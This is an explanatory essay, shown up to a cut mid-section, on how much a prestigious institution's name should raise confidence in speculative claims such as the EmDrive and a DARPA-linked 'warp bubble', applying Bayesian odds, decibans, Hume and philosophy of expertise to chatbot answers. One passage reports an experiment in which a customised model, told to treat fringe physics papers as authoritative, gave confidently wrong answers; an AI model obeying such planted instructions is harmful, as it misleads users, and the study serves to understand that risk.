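# Calibrating AI answers when speculative scientific claims carry prestigious institutional names

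## What an institution's name on a scientific claim does and does not tell you

Scientific claims usually reach the public with an institution's name attached. Institutional branding is a visible link between a claim and a respected body, such as an employer, funder, host laboratory, journal or press office. For readers who cannot check the physics, the name is often the best available clue to whether a claim is reliable. It is a much poorer clue for a small class of claims that are speculative, or that most specialists reject, but that still carry the name of NASA, *Nature* or DARPA, the US Defense Department's agency for high-risk research. People now ask AI chatbots about such claims, and every answer implies a view of how much confidence the name justifies.

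One such question is "Has NASA shown that the EmDrive works?" The EmDrive, a British invention, is a closed chamber in which microwaves bounce around. Its backers say the microwaves push the device forward without propellant, which would violate conservation of momentum, one of the best-tested laws in physics.

If someone asks a chatbot whether the "EM drive" engine works, "yes" is the wrong answer, even though a team at NASA's Johnson Space Center reported a small thrust in a 2014 conference abstract and again in a 2016 journal article, as Physics Today's *Peer-reviewed NASA “EM drive” report draws media enthusiasm and doubt* (2016) recounts. A group in Dresden later rebuilt the NASA set-up and traced the thrust to heat. "No" is correct but tells the user almost nothing, and someone who has the 2016 article open will conclude that the chatbot has never heard of it. "NASA says so" misrepresents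 the agency. In 2015, before the journal article appeared, NASA officials called the work "a small effort that has not yet shown any tangible results" in a statement to Howell, in *No Warp Drive Here*. Even if NASA had endorsed the engine, that answer would not explain why the user should believe it works.

A decent answer can say in a few sentences that a small NASA team published a measurement of a tiny force, and that NASA headquarters had already played down the work. It can add that a repeat of the experiment elsewhere found an ordinary cause for the force, and that the device is very unlikely to work as advertised.

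### What each link vouches for

A headline that starts with "NASA" or "DARPA-funded" can mean any of six things: the institution employs or once employed an author, paid for some of the work, hosted the test, published the paper, took out a patent, or endorses the conclusion. Only endorsement means the institution has judged the claim to be true, but headlines tend to present the other five as endorsements too.

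A person's job is evidence of their competence at it. Charles Buhler leads the electrostatics and surface physics laboratory at NASA's Kennedy Space Center, according to Air University, the US Air Force's education body. He also co-founded a private company, Exodus Propulsion Technologies, to develop a drive that needs no propellant. The Debrief, a news site, introduced the drive's inventor as "a veteran NASA scientist", but both the site and Buhler tell readers that the technology has no affiliation with NASA. His post is evidence that he understands electric forces, but not that anyone at NASA has checked the drive. A respectable post also doesn't distinguish mainstream scientists from their critics. In *The Ecology of Fringe Science and its Bearing on Policy*, Collins, Bartlett and Reyes-Galindo (2016) found that many physicists on the fringe are well qualified, hold university posts and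 have published in mainstream journals.

Funding shows that somebody thought a question was worth paying to study before anyone knew the answer. Howell quotes the astrophysicist Brian Koberlein, who compares NASA to venture capitalists because it spends most of its money on proven technology and some on very long shots. An institution may also have funded a different question from the one the claim addresses. DARPA paid for a study of Casimir cavities, tiny gaps between surfaces in which quantum theory predicts less energy than in empty space. *Worldline numerics applied to custom Casimir geometry generates unanticipated intersection with Alcubierre* (2021) reports that a calculation made during that study produced an energy pattern resembling the one that a theoretical faster-than-light "warp drive" would require. Nobody had built anything, but The Debrief's *DARPA Funded Researchers Accidentally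 Discover The World’s First Warp Bubble* announced a real warp bubble. A later correction explained that the structure would only theoretically produce one. Coffee or Die, a magazine site, then placed the project at NASA's Johnson Space Center. The lead researcher, Harold White, used to work there, but the paper lists its authors' affiliations as a private institute, a company and Texas A&M University, not NASA.

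A host laboratory vouches that a test took place and that the people running it had proper equipment, but it may not have checked their error analysis. The same laboratory can also get a negative result, which rarely gets as much attention as the original claim. In *Did the Navy Try to Design Its Own UFO?*, Eisner reports that, according to a spokesman, the US Navy spent three years and $508,000 testing the "Pais effect", the supposed basis of several exotic inventions by its engineer Salvatore Pais, and could not show that the effect exists.

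How much a publisher's name supports a claim depends on how the publisher checked it. The American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics (AIAA) publishes the peer-reviewed journal in which the EmDrive article appeared, but it also runs conferences for which reviewers see only the abstract, as The War Zone's *Navy’s Advanced Aerospace Tech Boss Claims Key ‘UFO’ Patent Is Operable* points out. The AIAA name alone therefore doesn't show how closely a paper was reviewed. Even peer review "doesn't guarantee that a finding or observation is valid", as Drake and Greshko (2016) reminded readers in *NASA Team Claims ‘Impossible’ Space Engine Works*, though some outlets treated the EmDrive's peer review as "peer approval".

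Patents are the most misleading of the six, because a government office grants them and the public assumes the inventions have been tested. The US patent office's *Guidelines for Examination of Applications for Compliance with the Utility Requirement* (2013) tell examiners to accept an applicant's factual statements about an invention's usefulness unless contrary evidence gives a skilled person reason to doubt them. An invention that does not work fails the requirement, but the courts apply this only to a device "totally incapable of achieving a useful result". One examiner did reject Pais's room-temperature superconductor as inoperative. Another at first rejected his craft that would reduce its own inertial mass, saying that nobody could build it, but the office granted that patent in December 2018. The Navy's spokesman later said that a patent can simply protect a concept.

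An official can endorse a claim without the institution endorsing it. James Sheehy, the chief technology officer of the Naval Aviation Enterprise, wrote to the patent office that the superconductor was "operable and enabled". Eisner notes that Sheehy's doctorate was in physiological optics. In the case of the craft, Pais's attorney answered the examiner by citing peer-reviewed papers and Sheehy's word, and news outlets then cited the resulting patent. Each step relied on the one before it, and none added a new measurement. The journals, the officer, the Navy and the patent office therefore give a chatbot roughly one piece of support for the claim, rather than four separate ones.

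### Fringe claims, preliminary claims and the stages between

A fringe claim, such as the EmDrive, conflicts with well-tested theory, and most specialists in the field reject it. A preliminary claim is compatible with known science, but nobody has independently reproduced it. The BICEP2 telescope team's 2014 announcement that it had seen traces of gravitational waves from the birth of the universe was preliminary. Cosmologists had reason to expect such a signal, but the claim failed because material in our own galaxy had produced what the team saw. Both claims carried prestigious institutional names and both were wrong, but before any follow-up, a sensible reader would have given the BICEP2 result far better odds of being right.

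Gradowski (2024), in *Fringe Theories*, argues for using "fringe" as a neutral word that doesn't imply a theory is false. She proposes to measure how fringe a theory is by its absence from the discipline's journals, its reliance on anomalies or reinterpreted data, and the number of scientific norms it violates. Her main example is continental drift, which geologists ridiculed for half a century and accepted after 1967. By their own account, the ridicule delayed research. She wants scientists to tolerate fringe theories, but by tolerance she means an attitude to research, not a degree of belief. A chatbot can likewise describe a theory's evidence fairly and still put its probability at one in a thousand.

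Claims also change status over time while the name on them stays the same. Many start as a conference abstract or as a preprint, a paper posted online before any journal has reviewed it. On arXiv, the main preprint server for physics, moderators check only whether a competent editor would send the paper to reviewers. Collins and colleagues report that in 2016 about 30 physics papers a month went into a "general physics" category, compared with some 3,500 in the specialist sections. Insiders understood that they need not take the "general physics" papers seriously. Outsiders miss this distinction, which the server's own pages did not explain.

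Peer review comes next, followed by attempts by others to get the same result. *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (National Academies, 2019) distinguishes reproducibility, which means getting the same answer from the original data and code, from replicability, which means getting consistent answers from new data. Neither settles a question alone. A replication can repeat the original mistake, and the National Academies warns that a single failure to replicate does not conclusively refute a claim. A claim gains acceptance when evidence accumulates across different studies, a point Thomas (2019) draws from the same report in *Report Puts Scientific Replicability and Reproducibility Under the Microscope*.

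Some papers lose standing after publication. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals, recommends that editors correct small errors that leave the conclusion standing and retract papers when there is clear evidence that the findings are unreliable or misrepresented, according to Science Editor's *Committee on Publication Ethics Updates Retraction Guidelines*. Editors can also publish an expression of concern, a public warning that a paper's reliability is in doubt. The updated rules call for retraction when nobody can verify who wrote a paper, according to Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*. So a retraction usually counts heavily against a claim, but readers need to check the notice for the reason.

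### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

If an institution's name should change our confidence in a claim, we need a way to judge the resulting confidence. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches how often claims made at that confidence turn out to be true. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70% of the claims they give a 70% probability will be true. Discrimination is the ability to give true claims higher probabilities than false ones, whatever the absolute numbers. The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, counting true claims as 1 and false claims as 0, and lower scores are better.

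Suppose ten surprising claims all carry a famous name, and two of them turn out to be true. A forecaster who trusts the name gives each claim 0.90. Each true claim then costs (1 − 0.90)² = 0.01 and each false one costs 0.90² = 0.81, so the score is (2 × 0.01 + 8 × 0.81) / 10 = 0.65. Other habits do better or worse:

| Forecaster | Probabilities given | Calibrated? | Discriminates? | Brier score |
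|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts the name | 0.90 to all ten | No | No | 0.65 |
| Doubts everything | 0.05 to all ten | No | No | 0.18 |
| Knows only the overall rate | 0.20 to all ten | Yes | No | 0.16 |
| Ranks well, overstates | 0.99 to the two true claims, 0.90 to the rest | No | Perfectly | 0.65 |
| Weighs the evidence | 0.70 to the two true claims and one false one, 0.05 to the rest | Nearly | Well | 0.07 |

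The forecaster who ranks every claim correctly scores no better than the one who cannot tell true claims from false ones, since both give the false claims a 90% probability. The forecaster who knows only the overall rate is perfectly calibrated but useless to anyone asking about a particular claim. Doubting everything scores reasonably well here only because eight of the ten claims were false. If eight had been true, doubting everything would have scored 0.72, worse than the 0.17 for trusting the name.

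### How a name reaches a model

A source's name can enter a language model's answer by three routes. The first is the training text. People write about some institutions with more trust than others, and *Whose Facts Win?* (2026), a study of how models choose between conflicting sources, argues that models pick up these preferences without anyone teaching them, though it adds that this does not give a model beliefs it could introspect on. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) reports such built-in credibility ratings for news brands in models that read images as well as text, but it covers only eight outlets and compares the models' ratings with a contested professional rating. In physics the training text mostly helps. *Large language models eroding science understanding* (Collins, Grote and colleagues, 2026) observes that mainstream work dominates online material on technical subjects, so a model's default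 answers tend to follow it.

Retrieval is the second route: software supplies the model with documents found by search, and the model bases its answer on them. If the top result is a headline that treats funding as endorsement, the answer does too. Collins and Grote's team showed how much supplied documents can change an answer when the model is also instructed to trust them. They loaded ten papers from viXra, a repository for alternative physics, into a customised version of GPT-5.1 and told it to treat them as authoritative and not to compare them with mainstream work. When asked whether a deeper law explains the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetism, the ordinary model said that none is yet known, and two physicists scored its answer 6 and 10 out of 10. The customised model said yes, and both physicists scored its answer 1. The team changed the documents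 and the instructions together, so the test cannot show what effect the papers would have had alone.

The third route is the user's own prompt, as when somebody writes "NASA has proved that..." and asks what follows. The model then has only the user's word that NASA is connected to the claim. A prompt can also include better information than a name. In one experiment in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026), the prompt gives each fictional informant's record of past accuracy before the model judges a new claim. Drawing on earlier work, the paper distinguishes between misjudging a source's reliability and judging it correctly but failing to use that judgement. This distinction applies to all three routes, and the two failures need different remedies because better facts about NASA can help only with the first.

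### Deference and blanket doubt

Deference means adopting a source's conclusion because of who the source is, without weighing the evidence behind it. This differs from taking the source into account, which experts do constantly. Collins and colleagues report that gravitational-wave physicists ignored a published paper attacking their field partly because they had never heard of the author or the journal. Laypeople need such clues more, since they fall back on the source when they can't assess the content. A chatbot can cut them off from the source. *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* (2026) argues that readers then judge the chatbot's manner as though it were a source. A deferential answer therefore reaches them with the institution's authority but no way to see what lay behind it.

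The opposite error is to give every surprising claim a low probability regardless of its evidence. This is tempting because it takes little effort and scores well on a list of mostly failed breakthroughs. But in February 2016, a large collaboration backed by famous universities announced that it had detected gravitational waves, after decades of trying and at a cost of roughly a billion dollars. Within days, papers disputing the result appeared on viXra. The detection was real, and a chatbot trained to distrust surprising claims from prestigious institutions would have agreed with the papers disputing it.

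## How much a source's name should change a probability

A chatbot that trusts every famous laboratory and one that doubts every surprising result go wrong in the same way. Both skip two questions: how probable was the claim before the laboratory reported anything, and how often would such a laboratory report it if it were false? Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, combines the answers. It is easiest to use in terms of odds:

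*odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio*

Odds are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 20% means odds of 1 to 4. The starting odds come from the prior probability, which is the probability a person gives the claim before hearing the report. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the report if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

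Suppose a well-run laboratory is looking for a small effect. If the effect is real, the laboratory reports a positive result with probability 0.5, since small effects are easy to miss. If there is no effect, it reports a positive result with probability 0.01, through chance or an uncaught error. The likelihood ratio is 0.5 / 0.01 = 50, so a positive report multiplies the odds that the effect is real by 50, whatever the effect is.

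Suppose a report from a prestigious laboratory multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 50. A careful reader might initially give a reactionless drive such as the EmDrive a one-in-a-million chance of working, because it would break the conservation of momentum. The report raises that to about 1 in 20,000, so the claim is still almost certainly false. The same reader might give 2% to the claim that a new material is a superconductor, meaning that it carries current without resistance, at an unusually high temperature, because no known law forbids that. A similar report from the same laboratory changes the odds from 1 to 49 to 50 to 49, or about 50%.

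Both priors are illustrative, and people will disagree about them. The report does not settle their disagreement. Someone who initially gives the drive a 1 in 10,000 chance of working ends at about 1 in 200, still a hundred times more confident than the first reader.

Wartime codebreakers simplified this arithmetic by using logarithms, which let them add pieces of evidence instead of multiplying them. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio is the weight of evidence. *Sulla decifratura di Enigma* (2020) describes how they slid one enciphered message along another, counted the matching letters, and converted the count into a weight for or against the guess that the messages lined up. In *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography*, a wartime paper released decades later, Alan Turing (2015) measured weight in decibans, which are ten times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio. His example is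 a man who may have died of heart failure. Dying in bed scores 4.3 decibans in favour, having a father who died of heart failure scores 3.8, and having a bedroom on the ground floor scores 10, for a total of 18.1. Turing can add the scores only because he assumes that the three facts are independent, both among men who died of heart failure and among men who did not.

A likelihood ratio of 50 adds 17 decibans. The drive starts 60 decibans below even odds, so one report raises it to 43 below. Four such reports from unconnected teams would raise its probability to about 86%, and refusing to take it seriously at that point would be blanket doubt.

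### Cato and the Indian prince

In *Of Miracles* (1748, reprinted in 1910), the philosopher David Hume quotes a Roman proverb about a statesman famous for his integrity: "I should not believe such a story were it told me by Cato". Hume thought that we trust witnesses only because experience has taught us that their reports usually match the facts. When a witness reports something that never happens, experience also counts against the report, and we have to weigh the evidence on each side. He concluded that testimony can establish a miracle only if its falsehood would be more miraculous than the event itself. In probability terms, a false report must be less probable than the event was beforehand. The laboratory in the example reports non-existent effects one time in a hundred, and the drive had one chance in a million of working, so the laboratory's report fails Hume's test.

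Hume also describes an Indian prince who refused to believe the first accounts he heard of frost. The prince was wrong, but Hume says he "reasoned justly" and was right to demand very strong testimony. Frost lay outside the prince's experience but did not contradict it, because he had never seen water in a cold climate. A new superconductor likewise lies outside physicists' experience, because they have not tried most possible materials, whereas a reactionless drive contradicts their experience.

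Millican (2025), in *Weighing Up Hume's 'Of Miracles'*, notes that philosophers still disagree about what Hume's argument means and whether it works. Hume calls uniform experience a "full proof" against a miracle. A reader who took that to mean a prior of zero could never change their mind, because zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is zero. Hume himself allows that testimony could be strong enough to outweigh this proof. A chatbot should likewise stay open to evidence by giving even a reactionless drive a small probability instead of zero.

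### What a good name is worth

In the example, the 17 decibans came from the measurement and the laboratory's reputation together. To isolate the effect of the name, suppose an unknown laboratory reports the same positive result. It finds real effects just as often as the famous laboratory but reports false ones with probability 0.1, which is ten times the famous laboratory's rate. Its result has a likelihood ratio of 5, or 7 decibans, so the famous name adds the other 10. Those 10 decibans matter a great deal for the superconductor, whose probability rises to 9% after the unknown laboratory's result and 50% after the famous one's. For the drive, the probabilities are 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 20,000, and hardly anybody would act differently on the two. The tenfold gap is only an assumption, and whether famous laboratories really make so many fewer mistakes is an empirical question.

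It also assumes that the laboratory stands behind the result. Hume wanted witnesses whose reputation gave them "a great deal to lose" if caught in a falsehood. An institution risks little when one of its employees promotes a drive through a private company. And an agency with thousands of scientists and engineers probably employs someone who will back almost any idea. If a headline about a "NASA scientist" supporting the drive has a probability of 0.9 when the drive works and 0.6 when it doesn't, the likelihood ratio is 1.5, less than 2 decibans.

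Even an excellent laboratory's result can raise the odds of a claim by only a limited amount. A team may calculate that chance would produce its signal once in a million trials, but the result could be wrong for other reasons. *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Ioannidis, 2005), an essay mainly about medical research, adds a term for bias, *u*, which is the share of analyses that should have found nothing but that researchers still present as findings because of faulty design, selective reporting or similar problems. Even if chance errors are negligible, the probability that a finding is true cannot exceed *R* / (*R* + *u*), where *R* is the prior odds, so the likelihood ratio cannot exceed 1/*u*. If a hidden fault produces a false finding in one of every hundred experiments that should have found nothing, a positive result from that laboratory can multiply the odds by at most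 100, or 20 decibans. As Hume's maxim implies, a one-in-a-million claim can become more likely than not only if *u* is below about one in a million.

Goodman and Greenland (2007) objected that the model drastically understates what studies can show, since it treats even a meta-analysis, which pools many studies, as modest evidence. Ioannidis (2007) replied that he had never claimed that no study could be convincing, and pointed out that the credibility of findings in his own examples ranges from 0.1% to 85%. The objection is a good reason not to give every positive result the same 17 decibans, since a large, clean trial deserves more than a faint signal at the edge of an instrument's range. But Goodman and Greenland agree with Ioannidis that a finding's probability depends on much more than its statistical significance, so neither side supports skipping the prior.

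### The experiments nobody announced

The calculation so far assumes that one laboratory ran one test. If 20 independent teams, all as good as the first, look for the same effect and the public hears only about positive results, a report that "a leading laboratory" has seen the effect shows only that at least one of the 20 got a positive result. The probability of that is 1 − 0.5²⁰, or almost 1, if the effect is real, and 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 0.18, if it is not. The likelihood ratio therefore falls from 50 to about 5.5, or 7.4 decibans, although no team did anything wrong. The probability of the superconductor claim is now about 10% instead of 50%.

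The missing results would have been more informative than the announced one. If the reader learned that all 20 teams had tried and 19 had seen nothing, the evidence would count against the effect by a factor of roughly 8,700, because a real effect that each team has an even chance of detecting would almost never show up just once in 20 attempts. It is therefore more useful to ask who else has looked for a surprising result than who found it, though the answer is often much harder to get.

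Ioannidis gives an example in which a team tests 100,000 gene variants for a link with schizophrenia. About ten are truly linked, so each variant has a one in ten thousand chance of being linked before testing. If the test has a 60% chance of detecting a real link and a 5% chance of a false alarm, a positive result raises the probability to 12 in ten thousand. If bias also causes a tenth of the analyses that would have found nothing to be reported as findings, the probability is only 4.4 in ten thousand. If instead ten unbiased teams test the same variant and at least one reports a link, his formula gives about 2.5 in ten thousand (the article prints 1.5). He concludes that as more teams enter an exciting field, an isolated positive result becomes weaker evidence.

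The remedy is for other teams to try to replicate that result and publish what they find either way. Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007) show in *Most Published Research Findings Are False* that replication raises the probability that a finding is true. They also cite a survey of 166 links between genes and diseases, each studied at least three times, of which only six replicated consistently.

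### Ten headlines and one experiment

A striking claim can appear on dozens of websites within days, and a chatbot with a search tool may retrieve ten of them. Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, a paper on how a novice can choose between experts who disagree, uses Bayes' rule to calculate how much evidence each additional believer adds. If X and Y both believe a claim, the likelihood ratio for the pair is the ratio for X's belief multiplied by a second ratio. This second ratio is the probability that Y agrees with X if the claim is true, divided by the probability that Y agrees with X if it is false. When Y repeats whatever X says, both probabilities are 1, so the second ratio is 1 and Y's agreement adds zero decibans of evidence.

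Even if Y agrees with X only 80% of the time, or 40%, the extra ratio is still 1 as long as that percentage is the same whether or not the claim is true. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector", and his examples include a guru's disciples and people who pass on a rumour. A news site that rewrites another site's story without consulting a physicist is in the same position.

Agreement does count if Y had some chance of catching X's mistake. Y might have run a separate experiment, or checked X's reasoning and found no flaws. A replication can be only partly independent. Suppose a second laboratory copies the first one's apparatus, including the part that may have produced a false signal. The copy has a 0.5 probability of detecting the effect if it is real, and a 0.4 probability of reproducing the false signal if it isn't. The second report then has a likelihood ratio of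 1.25 and adds one deciban, whereas a team that had designed its own apparatus would have added 17.

| What the reader learns | Likelihood ratio | Decibans | Drive, from 1 in a million | Superconductor, from 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An unknown laboratory reports a positive | 5 | 7 | 1 in 200,000 | 9% |
| A famous laboratory reports a positive | 50 | 17 | 1 in 20,000 | 50% |
| The same, and ten news sites repeat it | 50 | 17 | 1 in 20,000 | 50% |
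| At least one of 20 famous laboratories got a positive | 5.5 | 7 | 1 in 180,000 | 10% |
| A second laboratory confirms it with a copied apparatus | 62.5 | 18 | 1 in 16,000 | 56% |
| A second laboratory confirms it with its own design | 2,500 | 34 | 1 in 400 | 98% |

The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that we may treat experts as independent until we have reason to think otherwise. Goldman replied that people in one field very often take their views from a common third party. He concluded that counting experts can mislead, and that a small group of reliable, independent experts can outweigh a larger group who all follow the same leaders.

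### Reading the experiment instead of the name

A laboratory's name is indirect evidence about things the reader has not seen, such as whether the team calibrated its instruments and what happened when it ran the apparatus with the supposed cause switched off. Once a reader can inspect the data, the controls and other teams' attempts, the name adds little. Statisticians say that this direct evidence "screens off" the name, meaning that, given the evidence, a famous name is about as probable if the claim is false as if it is true, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1. The name may still provide some information, because a paper doesn't show the runs the team left out, and a laboratory's reputation bears on whether there were any. Successful replications by independent teams remove most of that remaining value.

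Perhaps only physicists can use this advice. Laypeople usually cannot tell a sound error analysis from a bad one, and language models often cannot either, so both may have to rely on the source's name. Several philosophers are pessimistic about what outsiders can do. Watson (2025), in *Expert Authority and Objectivity*, argues that the public is not equipped to judge disagreements between experts. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* recommends giving up Goldman's whole project.

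The reply is right that someone who cannot judge the data should use the name, but being unable to read an experiment does not make the name more informative. The name provides about 10 decibans of evidence both to a physicist who has not yet opened the paper and to a reader who never will, so the probability that the drive works stays near 1 in 20,000 for both.

Outsiders can also use evidence besides the name. Goldman lists five kinds, and an institutional affiliation belongs to only one of them, other experts' appraisals of someone's competence. The others are the arguments, the agreement of further experts, signs of bias, and track records.

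A novice cannot check most of the premises of an expert's argument, but can often see whether one side answers the other's objections. If critics say that heat could have produced the thrust, a reader who knows no physics can find out whether the proponents addressed this. Goldman treats answering objections as indirect evidence of who knows more, but warns that a polished debater can appear to do it without knowing more.

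On bias, he cites a study of published research on cancer drugs. Of the studies sponsored by non-profit organisations, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Companies may pick more promising drugs to study, but a favourable verdict is weaker evidence when it comes from a source that rarely gives an unfavourable one.

Goldman considers track records the most useful evidence because anyone will later be able to answer some questions that only experts can answer today. Few people can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in the next century, but everyone standing in the street that day will know. Another of his examples is landing a spacecraft on the Moon. That achievement is a good reason to trust NASA about spaceflight. It is a much weaker reason to believe that a few of its engineers have correctly measured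 a new physical effect, since the spacecraft reached the Moon using the physics that a reactionless drive would overturn.

The pessimists are most persuasive where experts divide evenly. Goldman himself doubts that a novice can learn much in that situation by counting the experts on each side, but he allows that counting may be reasonable when nearly all the other experts take one side. Fringe claims fit the second case by definition. A language model is also an unusual novice. Goldman separates a field's primary questions (does the drive work?) from its secondary ones (what evidence is there, and how have leading researchers reacted to it?), and he accepts that someone who has mastered only the secondary questions is an expert in a weak sense. A model that has absorbed the literature may be that kind of expert, and on a fringe claim a user mostly needs answers to the secondary questions.

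### Zagzebski's authorities and Lackey's advisers

Linda Zagzebski (2014), in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, thinks that in some cases it is a mistake to weigh an expert's word against your own evidence. On her view, an authority's belief "replaces my other reasons" and is not "simply added to them", which philosophers call preemption. The source then screens off the data, instead of the reverse. Someone counts as an authority for you if you conscientiously judge that you are more likely to reach the truth by believing what they believe than by working it out yourself, or that the resulting belief will better survive your own later reflection. A review of her book *Epistemic Authority* quotes a further condition, that your reason does not depend on what the authority believes, so if the authority had believed the opposite, you would have had reason to believe that instead.

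The main argument for preemption, which Zagzebski takes from the political philosopher Joseph Raz, is based on track records. Suppose an authority makes fewer mistakes than I do. If I give her opinion extra weight but sometimes overrule it, I do as well as she does when I follow her and make my usual number of mistakes when I don't, so I would do better to follow her every time. Zagzebski supports this with experiments in which a light flashes green 75% of the time and red the rest. People tend to guess green on about three quarters of the trials, which makes them right 62.5% of the time on average. Rats choose green every time and are right 75% of the time.

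Jennifer Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, replies that a person who follows the authority except when its statement is highly doubtful will do better than the rats. Recognizing a doubtful statement requires the background knowledge that preemption sets aside. Even someone who always followed the authority could do so because its word outweighed their other reasons, without replacing them.

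Lackey's other objections also apply to scientific claims that carry an institution's name. She imagines a pastor, whom a believer trusts on moral questions, announcing that women are morally inferior to men. If the pastor's word replaces the believer's other reasons, the believer has no basis for recognising the statement as outrageous. Zagzebski had considered a doctor who prescribes 4,000 pills an hour, and answered that the patient can stop regarding the doctor as an authority. Lackey says that doing so is still weighing the doctor's word against other reasons. She also asks what a believer should do when two authorities contradict each other, as NASA's engineers and its headquarters more or less did over the EmDrive. If an authority's word also excludes later evidence, a believer cannot respond properly to a failed replication or a retraction.

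Thomas Grundmann's *Preemptive Authority*, the strongest defence of preemption, concedes some of this. Grundmann imagines a pupil, Sara, who learns that, according to Einstein, there need not be an absolute fact about whether two events are simultaneous. This seems absurd to her. But Einstein knows everything about clocks and daily life that Sara knows, and he has already taken it into account. If she adjusts his verdict to fit her own experience, she counts that experience twice, and weighs it less well than he did. Grundmann concludes that the absurdity of an expert's statement is not by itself a reason to reject it, since some absurd-sounding statements are true.

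Grundmann, however, restricts preemption to reasons from within the expert's field that the expert has already considered. A layperson can still consult the opinions of other experts, which are nearly unanimous in the case of a reactionless drive. So Grundmann and Lackey can agree about the EmDrive, though they disagree about Sara. They disagree only when specialists collectively say something that a layperson finds incredible. In that case, a chatbot should side with the specialists on either view, because their independent agreement is strong evidence.

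Grundmann's point about double counting helps separate two kinds of expert report that both sides tend to blur: a verdict ("we have considered everything, and the drive works") and a measurement ("our balance moved"). A verdict already includes the expert's view of how plausible the claim was, so a reader who multiplies it by their own prior could count the same considerations twice. The reader still needs to apply a prior to a measurement, which includes no such view. When a claim has a famous name attached, headlines often report a measurement as a verdict.

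An institution is a weaker candidate for preemption than an individual like Einstein. Zagzebski began with individuals and small communities, and when the philosopher Tony Coady pressed her about large institutions, she granted that the people in power may not be the wisest and have an interest in keeping their position. Lackey would rather treat every expert as an adviser who must be able to answer questions, like an expert witness whose testimony a jury weighs with everything else. Her example is a cancer specialist who hasn't seen a patient's test results and tells him he has pancreatic cancer purely because a competent colleague said so. The diagnosis is correct, and the specialist may even know that it is, but Lackey thinks she shouldn't simply assert it because she can't explain it or respond to a challenge. By the same reasoning, a chatbot shouldn't simply assert a claim when the only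 support it can give is "NASA says so".

### When a claim counts against its source

The calculations above treat the laboratory's reliability as known. Usually it isn't, so an implausible report is also evidence about how reliable the laboratory is. If a stranger tells you that the Earth is flat, for example, you trust the stranger less.

In a simple model by Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, a reliable source reports the truth, while an unreliable one says "yes" with some fixed probability whether or not the claim is true. If a laboratory is reliable with probability 0.9, and an unreliable one would say "yes" with probability 0.2, then a "yes" from the laboratory has a likelihood ratio of 0.92 / 0.02 = 46, close to the 50 used before. When the claim has an even chance of being true, a "yes" raises our trust in the laboratory, meaning the probability that it is reliable, from 90% to 96%.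 For the superconductor, with a prior probability of 2%, trust falls to 47%, and for the drive it falls to about 1 in 22,000. Trust rises only if the claim's prior probability is higher than the probability that an unreliable source would say "yes", which is 20% here.

"Reliable" in this model should mean reliable on this question, with this apparatus. A strange result from a small NASA group is a reason to suspect the balance used for the measurement, but hardly any reason to distrust NASA's weather satellites. We also shouldn't lower the claim's probability again because we now trust the source less. Bayes' rule already accounts for the claim's improbability, so the lower trust should affect only how we treat the source's next report on the subject.

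Under this model, a reader whose prior is badly wrong will lose trust in honest sources for telling the truth, as geologists did with the advocates of continental drift. Independent confirmation can restore that trust. If another laboratory of the same quality also reports the superconductor, the probability of the claim rises to 98%, and trust in the first laboratory rises from 47% back to 96%.

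When independent sources agree, an odder report can end up more credible than an ordinary one. Bovens and Hartmann (2003), in *Testimony*, call this "too-odd-not-to-be-true" reasoning. Suppose two independent sources are each as likely to be guessing at random as to be reliable. If both pick the same one of two options, the probability that it is correct rises from 50% to 90%. If both pick the same one of a hundred options, the probability rises from 1% to 99%, because two guessers would rarely pick the same one. Two laboratories that separately find a material's resistance vanishing at the same unexpected temperature therefore provide much better evidence than two that merely report "a superconductor". Two teams that each report "some thrust" have agreed on very little, since many different faults can nudge a sensitive balance.

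## The record of two propulsion claims: the EmDrive and the warp bubble

The EmDrive is a good test of these principles because its record is unusually complete. It includes a positive result from a NASA laboratory, a peer-reviewed paper, a critical review by specialists, and two rounds of tests in Germany. Harold White led the NASA team. After leaving the agency, he led the team whose calculation became known as the "first warp bubble". That claim carried DARPA's name but involved no measurement. For both claims, we can work out what a calibrated chatbot should have told people using only what was public at the time.

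### Why a sealed cavity should stay put

A rocket moves forward by throwing exhaust backward. It gains as much forward momentum as the exhaust carries backward, so the total doesn't change. The EmDrive throws nothing out. It is a copper cone with its tip cut off and both ends closed, and an antenna fills it with microwaves. Its inventor, Roger Shawyer, proposed that the microwaves press harder on one end than on the other and that repeated bouncing amplifies the difference, according to *Thrust measurements and evaluation of asymmetric infrared laser resonators for space propulsion* (Neunzig, Weikert and Tajmar, 2021). But the microwaves also press on the sloping side wall, and that push cancels the difference between the ends. For the same reason, a driver can't move a car by pushing on the windscreen from inside.

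Light carries a little momentum, so the beam from a torch floating in space pushes the torch backward. The force is the power of the beam divided by the speed of light, or 3.3 micronewtons per kilowatt. (A micronewton is roughly the weight of a tenth of a milligram.) An engine that emits only light cannot exceed that. White's team eventually claimed 1.2 millinewtons per kilowatt, about 360 times as much.

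An engine like that would also violate conservation of energy. Its thrust adds energy to a ship at a rate equal to the thrust times the ship's speed. At 1.2 millinewtons per kilowatt, a ship travelling faster than about 830 kilometres per second would gain energy faster than its generator supplied it. For an engine that emits a beam of light, that threshold is the speed of light, which no ship can reach.

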